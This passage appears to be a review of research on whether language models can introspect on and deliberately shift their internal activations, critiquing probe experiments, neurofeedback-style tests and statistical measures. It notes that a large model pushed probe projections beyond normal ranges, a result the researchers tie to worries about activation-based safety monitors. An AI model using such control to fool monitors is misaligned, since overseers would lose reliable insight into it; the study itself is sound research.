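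*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the control tasks, where the model could write a moral sentence without knowing anything about its activations.

### A similar result with conflicting facts

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a related experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others, also from 2026. Its prompts contradicted something the model knew, for instance by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer, sorted the values into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from 30 examples. The team took success as evidence that the model could introspect on its beliefs.

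For comparison, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the layer-0 lists for two names, either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". These classifiers received neither the rest of the prompt nor any indication that it contained a conflict. The table gives the proportion of correct predictions. Random guessing among the three groups would be right a third of the time.

| Model, and the answer whose strength it predicts | Model's own predictions | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
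|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the names carry enough information because models have learned common names better, and how well a model has learned a fact affects how easily a prompt can override it. The models had only 30 examples, while the classifiers drew their training sentences from half of a set of 900, so the classifiers' small advantages mean little. It is still striking that two names without a sentence contain so much of the answer.

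### Tests that the text cannot solve

Other researchers have designed tests of self-report in which the text helps the model less, and Singh and colleagues review several. Felix Binder and others trained models to predict properties of their own responses, then compared each with a second model trained on the same information. Each model predicted its own responses better than the second model did. This is evidence of privileged access, but it does not show that the model monitors its internal states. Binder and his colleagues note that a model might work out the answer it would give and then describe it.

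Dillon Plunkett and others removed the clues from the text by choosing the facts at random. They invented 100 people, each choosing between items such as flats or refrigerators, and gave each person five random weights for features of the items. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed these weights, without stating the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training gave answers almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want could not explain the result. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

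This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the label predictions, but it concerns a different ability. The weights were lasting features of how the models made choices, and training may have stored a description of them that the models could later recall. A label in Ji-An and colleagues' task depends on how the model represents a particular sentence. The models also learned to make these choices through changes to their parameters, while Ji-An and colleagues studied what an unmodified model could report after reading examples.

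## Language models changing their own activations: which directions, which layers

A model can predict its labels without changing its activations. Ji-An and colleagues also set two tasks that test control, in which the model has to move its activations to the side of the median that the experimenters specify.

The prompt starts as in the prediction task. The last user message tells the model to "imitate the behavior of label 1", or of label 0, without copying any of the examples. As before, the model must work out from the examples what the labels stand for.

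In explicit control, the model writes its own sentence, and the researchers compute that sentence's projection. In implicit control, the researchers prefill a sentence drawn at random from the dataset, regardless of the label they asked for, so the model can only change how it processes the words.

Suppose the examples labeled 0 are mostly about cruelty, and the model is asked for label 0. In explicit control, it can write a sentence about kicking a dog. In implicit control, it is given a sentence, such as "Helping others is a positive action" (an illustration from Ji-An and colleagues), and would have to process it in a way that moves its activations toward those for cruel sentences.

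A positive Cohen's d means that projections differed as requested, with higher values after requests for label 1 than after requests for label 0. The full design has nine numbers of examples (0, then powers of two from 2 to 256), five layers evenly spaced from first to last, and the same eight directions as the prediction task. This gives 360 combinations per task for one model, and the researchers ran each one 100 times.

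### Cancelling the effect of the digits

A model might react to the digits themselves. If "1" has pleasant associations from its training data, a request to imitate label 1 could produce kinder sentences whatever the examples show. To prevent this from affecting the results, Ji-An and colleagues split the sentences into two groups, A and B, and swapped the labels in half of the runs:

| Label on group A | Label on group B | Label to imitate | Group the model should imitate |
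|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

Suppose imitating group A moves the projection by +0.5, imitating group B moves it by −0.5, and the digit 1 alone adds 0.4. The two A rows then give 0.5 and 0.9, averaging 0.7, and the two B rows give −0.1 and −0.5, averaging −0.3. The difference is 1.0, which is the true effect. Using only the rows where A has label 1 would give a difference of 1.4. Training people in opposite directions removes shared effects by the same subtraction.

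### Explicit control

Ji-An and colleagues plot their accuracies and values of d but do not state the numbers. For comparison, a model that imitated perfectly, by producing sentences typical of the requested half of the dataset, would have a d of about 2.6 if the projections of the dataset's sentences follow a bell curve. In that case, sentences above the median average 0.8 standard deviations above the middle and those below it average 0.8 below. The spread within each half is about 0.6, so d is 1.6 / 0.6.

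This benchmark is the same for every direction because d divides by the spread. A model that imitated labels from components 1 and 512 equally well would get the same d on both, although its activations vary far less along component 512. A low d on a late component therefore means that the model imitates those labels poorly, and the smaller variation alone cannot explain it.

With enough examples, Llama-3.1-8B could control its projection onto the probe direction at layer 16, the middle of the model. The effect generally grew with the number of examples, though not smoothly, which Ji-An and colleagues attribute to having only 100 runs for each point. The effect was largest for the probe direction, and larger for early components than for late ones. This order did not follow variance exactly, and Ji-An and colleagues mention, comparing components 1 and 2 with the probe direction, that factors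 other than variance seem to matter.

As Aoki and colleagues objected, the model needs no access to its activations to do any of this.

### Side effects on other directions

A prompt that asks a model to shift its activations along one direction may also shift them along others. Ji-An and colleagues therefore measured each prompt's effect on every direction, and found many off-target effects. They used only the size of these effects, not the sign, because a prompt about one direction does not specify which way the activations should move along another.

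The results form a grid with a row for each direction that a prompt targets and a column for each direction that it affects. A small grid with invented numbers shows how to read it:

| Prompt aimed at | Effect on component 2 | Effect on component 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Component 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Component 512 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the prompt aimed at component 512 moves component 2 more than component 512, so the model's control is imprecise. The last column shows a different failure. The prompt aimed at component 2 moves component 512 more than the prompt aimed at component 512 does, so the best way to move component 512 is to ask for a different component.

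The two versions of the paper differ on the second comparison. The first version reported that prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed elsewhere. The revised version reports that early components usually respond best to prompts aimed at them, while late components respond better to other prompts. Both descriptions concern Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 with 256 examples. The revised account is more reliable and fits the researchers' other results, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on small differences between early components.

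To put a number on the first comparison, Ji-An and colleagues define control precision:

control precision = size of the effect on the target / average size of the effect on components 1 to 512

If a prompt moves its target by 0.9 and the average component by 0.3, its precision is 3. If it moves its target by 0.2 and the average component by 0.3, its precision is about 0.67, which means it affected the average component more than its target.

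In explicit control, precision averaged above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The researchers conclude that the space of directions the model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B. It also held for implicit control, but precision was lower throughout, so side effects were larger relative to the intended effect.

The estimate of 32 to 128 is rough because the researchers tested no component between those two and know only that precision fell below 1 somewhere in that range. It also depends on the dataset, because the components describe how activations vary across these sentences. Sentences about chess would give different components, and perhaps a different number of controllable ones.

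The measure also uses absolute values, so a prompt that moved its target the wrong way would still score well. And these values don't average to zero even when a prompt has no real effect. With 100 runs per label, chance alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 for the target and for the other components, so precision would be around 1. A precision slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of control, but one well below 1 is more informative, because it means the prompt did change the activations, mostly along directions other than its target.

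Large side effects are unsurprising in explicit control. A model that writes about cruelty instead of kindness also changes the vocabulary and probably the length of its sentence, and each change can shift the projection onto many directions. Side effects are especially likely for late components. Their labels are nearly arbitrary, so a model that looks for a theme in them may find one that arose by chance, and writing on that theme moves its activations along whatever directions the theme affects.

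### Implicit control

When the experimenters chose the sentence, the effects followed broadly the same pattern but were much smaller. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model's own words contribute greatly to explicit control, but that some control remains without them.

Cohen's d exaggerates this gap somewhat because it divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the projections. In implicit control, the sentences are drawn at random from the dataset, so their projections vary widely whatever the model does. In explicit control, the model can write sentences that resemble one another, which reduces the spread as well as widening the difference between the averages. A difference in d between the tasks therefore reflects differences in both how far the activations moved and how varied the sentences were.

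Suppose that asking for label 1 instead of label 0 raises every sentence's projection by exactly 0.3, and that projections have a standard deviation of 1 across sentences. Then d is only 0.3, and with 100 runs for each label its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, which barely excludes zero even though the effect is the same for every sentence. A researcher could easily detect the effect by processing each sentence twice, once after each request, and comparing the two projections. Ji-An and colleagues' d doesn't use such pairs, because it treats the two sets of runs as independent groups.

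Implicit control still gives the more interesting result, because the same sentence has to produce different activations depending on the request. But predicting the next token in context can be enough to produce this difference. Suppose the fixed sentence begins "I found a wallet and". After a request to imitate cruel or dishonest examples, the model should predict something like "kept it", and after the opposite request something like "returned it". The activations at "and" would therefore differ, possibly along the moral direction.

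Whether this counts as control depends on the definition. Ji-An and colleagues require a process that both reads the activations and pushes them toward a target. Expecting a different continuation does push them, but it is less clear that it involves reading them, and a shift in the projection alone can't show whether it does.

### Why the first layers barely respond

Implicit control was close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that these layers may fail to process the instruction or to carry it out. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, can be inferred from how language models work. Two prompts can contain the same labelled examples and the same fixed sentence but have different target labels, 0 in one and 1 in the other.

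1. The prompts differ in a single token, the digit in the final request.
2. The fixed sentence has the same tokens in the same positions, so it starts with identical lists in both prompts, and identical projections.
3. The MLP step cannot create a difference where there is none, so a difference can enter only through attention to earlier tokens.
4. In layer 1, attention can use earlier tokens only as they were before any processing. The digit in the request is then just a "0" or a "1", with no information about the sentences that had that label.
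5. Any reaction to the bare digit should cancel out, because the researchers swap the labels. The expected d at layer 1 is therefore about zero.
6. By layer 2, the label after each example can hold information about the sentence before it. The tokens of the fixed sentence can hold the requested digit. Attention can now connect the two, by drawing on the examples whose label matches the request.

Two layers are the minimum, but a real model probably needs several more, because it can use "the sentences with label 1" only after it has represented what those sentences mean, and that takes some layers to compute. If so, even a very capable model can't follow the instruction in an early layer.

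Explicit control can show an effect even at the first layer, because a kind sentence and a cruel one contain different words, so their activations already differ before layer 1. Explicit control in early layers is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do internally.

### How the shift builds up

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the projection after layer L is a sum:

projection after layer L = projection of the input + contribution of layer 1 + … + contribution of layer L

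The gap between a request for label 1 and a request for label 0 is then also a sum of gaps, one for the input and one for each layer. The input's gap is zero when the sentence is the same for both requests. If five layers contributed gaps of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the total after the fifth would be 0.6, with no layer adding more than a third of it.

Ji-An and colleagues took the probe direction of one target layer and measured every layer's activations along it to see how the control effect forms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect rose gradually up to the target layer and sometimes levelled off after it. They conclude that many layers contribute. The pattern varied between models and datasets.

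Some of the rise may also come from the model's representation of morality gradually turning toward the direction that the researchers measured. They fitted the probe direction to the target layer, and an earlier layer may represent morality along a somewhat different direction. The earlier layer would then show a weak effect along the target layer's direction even if its activations had shifted strongly along its own. But the effect also grew with depth when the researchers measured it along each layer's own probe direction, so this turning probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

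The first version also reports a sharp fall in d at the last layer, which the researchers took as a sign that this layer was "actively erasing the control signals". They dropped this claim in the revised version. d can fall without any erasing, because it also falls when the spread grows. With a gap of 1.0 and a spread of 0.8, d is 1.25. If the last layer added unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1.5, the spread would rise to 1.7 and d would drop to 0.59, while the gap stayed at 1.0. Extra variation at the last layer is plausible because that layer prepares the choice of the next word, which varies a lot from token to token.

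In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a separate moral classifier on each layer and computed the labels from the classifiers' average output. The model controlled this average about as well as it controlled a single late layer (layer 24), or marginally better. But all the classifiers measured morality, so one kind of sentence could produce the target output from every one of them.

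### Larger models, and values outside the normal range

Control of the probe direction generally increased with model size and layer depth. The Llama 3 models had stronger effects than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size at the same relative depth. To save computing time, Ji-An and colleagues tested the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models on only two directions, and the 70-billion-parameter model with only 256 examples. It is therefore unknown whether the largest model would also need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same effect.

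A larger model could do better because it is better at changing its activations, or because it is better at working out from the examples what the labels mean. The second ability alone is enough to make performance rise with model size, because larger models are generally better at in-context learning.

Some evidence favours the second reason. In the LessWrong post *internal state control is a general property of llms*, researchers named a concept outright and told models to think about it, or not to, while they processed prefilled text. They tested 14 models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters, and the difference in effect between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size. Size therefore seems to matter much less when a model does not have to infer the target. But the experiment used different models and a different measure from Ji-An and colleagues' study, so it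 can't show how much of the trend in their results comes from inference.

In explicit control, Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed its projections onto the probe direction beyond the values it normally produced. The model had been prompted only for imitation, and Ji-An and colleagues expect that prompting it for extreme values would push the projections further. This result adds to their worry about safety checks that monitor activations.

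The projections beyond the normal range may come from the wording of the model's sentences. A model that has to show which kind of sentence it is imitating may write a blunter one than any in ETHICS. "I tortured him for fun and I would do it again" could have an extreme projection without any unusual processing. To test this, a researcher could give the 70B model the sentences it wrote, without the examples or the request, and compare the projections. If they stayed as extreme, the wording would explain the extreme values.

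### What meaning, variance and depth each contribute

In the abstract of the final paper, Ji-An and colleagues list three things that affect performance: the number of examples, whether the direction has a meaning, and how much variance it explains. The effect of the number of examples is the easiest to interpret, because they varied it while keeping the model, layer and direction the same. The effects of the other two, and of layer depth, are harder to separate.

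The probe direction had the largest effects, which is evidence that a direction's meaning affects how well a model can control it. Ji-An and colleagues found the same pattern on the four datasets, so the result does not depend on the examples being about morality. But each dataset provides only one direction chosen for its meaning, and that direction differs from the principal components in other ways. The researchers fitted it to labels that people had assigned from the text, so a reader can easily guess what the examples have in common. A principal component can also track a property of the text that nobody has named, which the model could then imitate. Comparing the probe direction with the components therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of meaning.

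For variance, the contrast between early and late components is clear, and it held on both control tasks and in the larger model, but late components also have nearly arbitrary labels. If the model can't infer what the labels have in common, it will fail to imitate them whether or not it could move its activations along that direction. Unlike the monkeys, which saw the cursor respond to each attempt, the model can't search for a solution, so its failure on component 512 may show only that the examples did not make the task clear.

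The main comparison across layers changes the direction as well as the layer, because each layer has its own probe direction and components. Another analysis keeps the probe direction fixed so that only the layer changes, but earlier layers may represent the same meaning along a different direction. The weak implicit control in early layers has a firm explanation. When the text is fixed, information about the request can arrive only through attention, and it takes several layers to become useful. This doesn't explain why control keeps growing in the later half of the model, where the information should already be available. Expectations about the next word become stronger toward the output, which might account for some of that growth.

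An experiment could separate the effects of meaning and variance by choosing directions that match on one and differ on the other. Ji-An and colleagues suggest testing directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many components, often ones that people can interpret. A researcher could pick pairs of these directions with the same variance, only one of which has an obvious meaning, and ask the model to control each. The model would still have to infer its target from examples. Repeated attempts, with a score after each, would show whether it fails on a direction because it can't identify it or because it can't move its activations along it.

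## The test with one fixed sentence and an unexplained score

Ji-An and colleagues gave each model one attempt at control and no score for it. Aoki and colleagues doubted that the earlier results showed control of activations at all, so they designed a test with repeated feedback, as in decoded neurofeedback. A model repeats the same sentence 50 times and gets a number after each repetition, with no explanation of what the number measures.

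### Succeeding without access to the activations

Suppose the examples labelled 1 in a prompt are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about harming them. A model asked to imitate label 1 writes that kindness is always worthwhile. The words of that sentence push its activations to the moral side of the probe direction, as they would in any text that contained them. Aoki and colleagues call this the trivial mechanism. In what they call the metacognitive mechanism, the model instead learns something about the probe direction from its own activations and uses it to shift them. Explicit control cannot distinguish the two, because both produce a high score.

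In implicit control, the experimenters choose the sentence, which removes the first route. But Aoki and colleagues argue that the model may still be planning its own reply. After reading cruel examples and a request to imitate them, it may have begun to prepare a cruel sentence, and its activations on the prefilled words could reflect that plan. The probe would then detect a shift in the requested direction, even though the model had only read the examples and prepared to continue them.

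Two studies provide independent evidence that models plan ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations on the prompt. The classifiers could predict properties of the whole reply, such as its length or which character the model would choose for a story. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that the model planned less far ahead, comparable to 5 to 10 tokens, and reported that it mostly forms or refines its plan at a paragraph break.

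It is less clear how long a plan lasts once prefilled text contradicts it. If the plan fades, the shift should be largest on the first few tokens of the sentence and then shrink. Ji-An and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole sentence, which hides any such change. Aoki and colleagues did not test the idea either, so the planned reply remains a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of implicit control.

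### What counts as privileged access

A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from what the person says or how they look. Philosophers call this privileged access. Aoki and colleagues took their version of the idea from a dispute about whether a language model can report its sampling temperature.

The temperature T controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the token i has score s_i, its probability is

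p_i = e^(s_i / T) / (sum of e^(s_j / T) over all tokens j)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2, so higher temperatures produce more surprising text. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini, a Google model, to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini answered correctly. They counted this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had led to the answer.

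In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected to Comsa and Shanahan's definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. A correct answer meets the definition, but nobody would call it introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues proposed that a process is introspection only if it gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

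They then repeated the elephant test on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They varied the subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from a video game) and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or simply a sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real temperature. In another test, models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). The models did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

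Aoki and colleagues describe this result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but Song and colleagues found that neither the writer nor the outsider beat chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the self-reports followed the style of the text. It is a poor test of whether the writer has a privileged advantage, because the temperature acts on the token scores after the last layer and ordinarily affects the model's later computation only through the text.

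For their own test, Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two things hold:

- An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it.
- The model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

This comparison is narrower than Song and colleagues' because their outsider may use any method that takes little enough computation. It also doesn't show what the access consists of. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, and a model could pass Aoki and colleagues' test without any separate mechanism for examining itself.

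### Fifty turns with the same sentence

The first message invites the model to play a "score maximization game". It says that the user will score each reply by their own criteria and that the model must output only one given sentence. The model writes the sentence, software computes a score from the model's activations, and the next message gives the score. The model then writes the same sentence again.

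To compute the score, Aoki and colleagues apply a logistic regression probe to the sentence's average activations at one layer, which gives a probability p for label 1. Each sentence goes through three kinds of session:

| Session | Score shown | Example with p = 0.734 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards label 1 | 100p, rounded down | 73 |
| Rewards label 0 | 100 minus the score above | 27 |
| Random | Any whole number from 0 to 100 | No relation to p |

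If a model can learn to raise its score, p should go up when the session rewards label 1 and down when it rewards label 0. The face experiment used the same design, with one group training toward liking and the other toward disliking. The random sessions correspond to sham feedback.

The researchers used three datasets. For sentiment, they took film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (label 1 means positive) and kept only those that people had rated as neutral, which left p room to move either way. They drew the other sentences from particular subsets of ETHICS (label 1 means acceptable) and True-False (label 1 means true), without selecting them by such ratings. They used 256 sentences from each dataset except True-False, from which they used 245.

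The researchers ran every experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with probes at five depths from the first layer to the last. After each turn, they also asked the model, in a separate branch of the conversation, whether the sentence was positive or negative, acceptable or unacceptable, true or false. People trained by decoded neurofeedback may come to like a face more, and this question tests whether the model's reports change in a similar way.

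### What happened to the scores

On the sentiment sentences, with the probe at the middle layer, p and the share of sentences that the models called positive both rose over the 50 turns in all three kinds of session. In the sessions that rewarded label 0, a rising p means a falling score, so the models got worse at the game on average. Something other than feedback caused most of the rise, perhaps the growing length of a repetitive conversation.

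The main test therefore compares the two kinds of rewarded session on the last turn, sentence by sentence. Three datasets, four models, five depths and two measures (the probe output and the model's own report) make 120 tests, of which 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Counting them by model and dataset shows how unevenly they fell:

| Model | Sentiment (of 10) | ETHICS (of 10) | True-False (of 10) | Total (of 30) |
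|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All models | 24 (of 40) | 13 (of 40) | 8 (of 40) | 45 (of 120) |

Chance cannot explain all 45 significant results, because the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among them to 5 per cent, or about two. But the pattern is odd if the results reflect a general ability. The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one, and the larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one, whereas Ji-An and colleagues had found that control generally grew with model size.

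The effects were also small. Cohen's d for the probe output was below 0.5 in every setting. As in implicit control, a small but very regular shift can give a low d. For the models' reports, the researchers used Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₀)

All of these were also below 0.5, but that limit still allows sizeable effects. If a model called 62 per cent of sentences positive after one kind of feedback and 38 per cent after the other, h would be 0.48, and that difference would matter to anyone relying on the model's reports.

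### No common pattern across layers

Ji-An and colleagues found that control increased with depth. The significant results of Aoki and colleagues, sorted by the layer that supplied the score, do not follow that pattern overall:

| Depth of the probe | Sentiment (of 8) | ETHICS (of 8) | True-False (of 8) | All (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| One quarter | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
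| Middle | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Last layer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Sentiment comes closest, rising up to three quarters of the depth and dropping at the end. True-False trends in the opposite direction. Neither trend is strong evidence, because each cell has only eight tests and tests on neighbouring layers of the same model are far from independent.

In the first layer, four of the 12 tests on the probe output were significant (Qwen3-8B on sentiment, and three of the four models on True-False). These results cannot come from learning which activations received the earlier scores, because the first layer can use earlier tokens only in their unprocessed form. Its output can still be affected by the digits in the score messages, which differ between the two kinds of session.

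### A reaction to the numbers themselves

A model's reaction to the digits could also explain some of the results in later layers. Suppose that high scores work like praise and make the model's activations a little more "positive", and that low scores do the opposite. If a sentence starts at p = 0.6, the label-1 session shows 60 and the label-0 session shows 40. p then ends up higher in the label-1 session, as the researchers predicted, without the model learning anything about the score. If the sentence starts at p = 0.4, the same reaction makes p lower in the label-1 session, contrary to the prediction.

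Many of the differences were in the wrong direction. The tests were one-sided, so a reliable effect in the wrong direction gives a P value close to 1. P was 0.99 or higher in at least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe output, when chance alone would give fewer than one. Qwen3-32B moved the wrong way on ETHICS at four of the five depths. Qwen3-8B, the most successful model, moved the wrong way on all three datasets when the probe was a quarter of the way up the model.

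In the same three sets of sessions, Qwen3-8B's reports shifted significantly in the expected direction. It called more sentences positive, acceptable or true when the feedback rewarded that label, but the activations that the feedback measured moved in the opposite direction. Control of the activations would not produce this combination. A model might well answer "positive" more often after seeing a run of high scores, and anyone reading the conversation could do the same.

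This explanation is an inference from the published P values. The researchers could easily check it by dividing the sentences by whether p started above or below one half and seeing whether the effect reverses direction. If it does not, the case for some real control in Qwen3-8B becomes stronger.

### Does a fixed sentence leave anything to control?

Aoki and colleagues give three replies to the objection that fixing the text also fixes the activations, so that no model could pass. First, if fixed text did determine the activations, that would settle the question, because a model could not change them independently of what it writes. Second, Ji-An and colleagues also fixed the text in implicit control and still found differences. Third, human studies fix the image too, for example by showing people the same face on every trial, yet people learn to change their brain activity while viewing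 it.

The comparison with faces is looser than it sounds. In the experiment by Shibata and colleagues, each face disappeared before the person began trying to enlarge the disc. For the next six seconds the screen showed only a green point, and the person could think about anything. The model has no such interval, because its score comes from its activations on the words it has to repeat. Its task is more like having to change the activity in your visual cortex while looking at a picture.

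The results are a better answer to the worry. The text stayed almost constant while p drifted upwards over 50 turns, so the activations had some room to move, even though a fixed sentence leaves the model less freedom than a blank screen leaves a person.

### How much a failure proves

Aoki and colleagues told the models which sentence to write but did not prefill it, so a model could write a different one. On average, 93.7 per cent of replies matched the sentence exactly, and the lowest rate was 87.8 per cent, for Llama-3.1-70B on True-False. When a reply differs from the fixed sentence, its wording can affect the score again. The sentiment sentences had the lowest average match rate, 91.3 per cent, and also the most significant results, as one would expect if altered wording contributed. But altered wording can't explain all the results, since Qwen3-8B matched the sentence most often and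 had the most significant results of the four models.

The probes were also imperfect, classifying new sentences correctly 73.1 per cent of the time on average and doing best in the middle layers. Each probe was tested on 50 activation lists from each of 20 sentences, so the accuracy of any single probe is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. Because some probes were weak, some scores followed directions only loosely related to sentiment, morality or truth, though even these scores were a fixed function of the activations and not random. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that directions without a clear meaning were hard to control.

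Rounding also makes small changes harder to detect. A shift of 0.1 in the probe's weighted sum changes the score by two or three points when p is near 0.5, but by only about a fifth of a point when p is 0.98, which usually won't change the displayed number. A model whose sentence started near either end of the scale would get almost no information from small successes.

Even with a good probe, the model has little to learn from. A person's brain activity varies from trial to trial, and a reward can strengthen whatever variation happened to help. These models always chose the most probable token and their weights never changed, so with the sentence fixed, their activations varied only because the conversation grew. From at most 49 earlier scores, a model would have to work out which of thousands of dimensions mattered. A model could fail at this and still be able to move its activations along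 a direction it had identified.

To test part of this concern, the researchers told the models that each score came from a trained probe applied to their internal activations. The number of significant tests fell from 45 to 38, and the largest d was 0.25, so the models' failure was not due only to the lack of this information. The prompt still did not name the concept the probe detected, which made the added information of little help.

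Aoki and colleagues accept that failure on their test does not rule out the ability, and that a model outside their four might do better. They regard success as sufficient evidence of control through privileged access. A large and consistent effect would be sufficient, but a small, statistically significant difference between the label-1 and label-0 sessions would not, because the displayed numbers could easily cause one. On the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, they wrote that the models "do not demonstrate control". In the full paper they wrote "do not demonstrate reliable control", which fits the 45 scattered results better.

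Their test also cannot show how the models in the earlier study succeeded, because it changed several things at once. It removed the examples, replaced the binary label with a score from 0 to 100, and allowed 50 attempts instead of one. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, point out that the new result is consistent with the objection that the models had merely continued a pattern in the text, but does not prove it. To find out, they let a different model write the sentences.

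## Separating skill at the task from access to one's own activations

Baldelli and colleagues call the model whose activations produce the score the subject, and the model that writes the sentences the writer. In the earlier experiments one model played both parts. If its score then moves as the instructions ask, there are three possible explanations:

- The conversation shows which kinds of sentence score well, and the writer produces more of them.
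- The writer chooses sentences with the help of something it can detect in its own activations.
- The subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Suppose sentences about the sea score well. If a model mentions a beach, gets a score of 80 and moves on to ships, it has learned from the conversation, as any attentive reader could. If it finds high-scoring sentences more reliably than an equally skilled outsider, it must be using something the outsider lacks, presumably access to its own activations. If the same sentence about tax forms scores higher when the model is trying to raise the score than when it is trying to lower it, the model has changed how it processes the words.

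Baldelli and colleagues count only the second and third explanations as control, and they ran an experiment for each to separate it from ordinary learning. In the first experiment, models write for each other as well as for themselves. In the second, the sentence is fixed, so the models write nothing.

### Forty-two scores, most of them hard to guess

A score with an obvious meaning makes the writer's job easy. If the score comes from a sentiment probe, a few cheerful sentences reveal the rule. Singh and colleagues had avoided this by training probes on shuffled labels, and Baldelli and colleagues took up the idea on a larger scale. They built 42 readouts and designed 36 of them to have no simple relation to the text:

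| Family | Number | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Position along probe directions for sentiment, morality and truthfulness |
| Principal component bands | 12 | Position along random directions among components 20–199, 200–999 or 1,000–2,999 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Position along directions in the part of the activations that a separate model's summary of the sentence does not predict |
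| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply the activations turn or change from token to token |

The software reads activations one third and two thirds of the way through the model. It computes the same nineteen readouts at each depth. Four more readouts, all in the geometry family, compare the depths.

For the first three families, the software takes each token's activations h, subtracts the average μ over 20,000 sentences from the web, and computes the cosine of the angle between the result and the chosen direction v:

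readout = average over tokens of cos(h − μ, v)

The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the list. In the earlier example, the list (2, −1, 3) had a projection of 3.6 onto (0.6, 0, 0.8) and has a length of 3.74, so its cosine is 0.96. Doubling every entry doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.96, so a model cannot raise this score just by scaling up all its activations.

Each of the 12 directions from the component bands mixes many components, whereas Ji-An and colleagues tested components one at a time. To choose the 12, the researchers drew 100 random directions for each band and depth and scored 2,000 sentences along each. They kept the two directions whose scores were hardest to predict from simple properties of the text, such as its length, the length of its words and the probability the model assigned to it.

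The use of encoder residuals extends this approach. An encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its content. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the subject's activations from this summary, then looked for directions in the residuals, the part of the activations that the formula failed to predict. Even perfect understanding of what a sentence means should therefore help a writer little.

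The geometry readouts treat the activations on successive tokens as points on a path, rather than measuring activations along a direction. If three tokens have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the path goes right and then up, turning by 90 degrees. A sentence's curvature is the average of these angles. Few people could say what gives one sentence a higher curvature than another.

The scores still depend on the text, because the activations come from it. A direction that sentence length does not predict may still vary with topic or style, and the encoder formula misses nonlinear relations. The design makes the rule hard to guess at first, but a writer who receives scores might still discover it.

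Finally, the researchers put all the readouts on one scale, using 256 reference sentences:

score = 50 + 100 × (readout − median) / (99th percentile − 1st percentile)

If the median cosine is 0.02 and the two percentiles are −0.08 and 0.12, a sentence with a cosine of 0.05 scores 50 + 100 × 0.03 / 0.20, or 65. An unusual sentence can score below 0 or above 100.

### Five writers and five subjects

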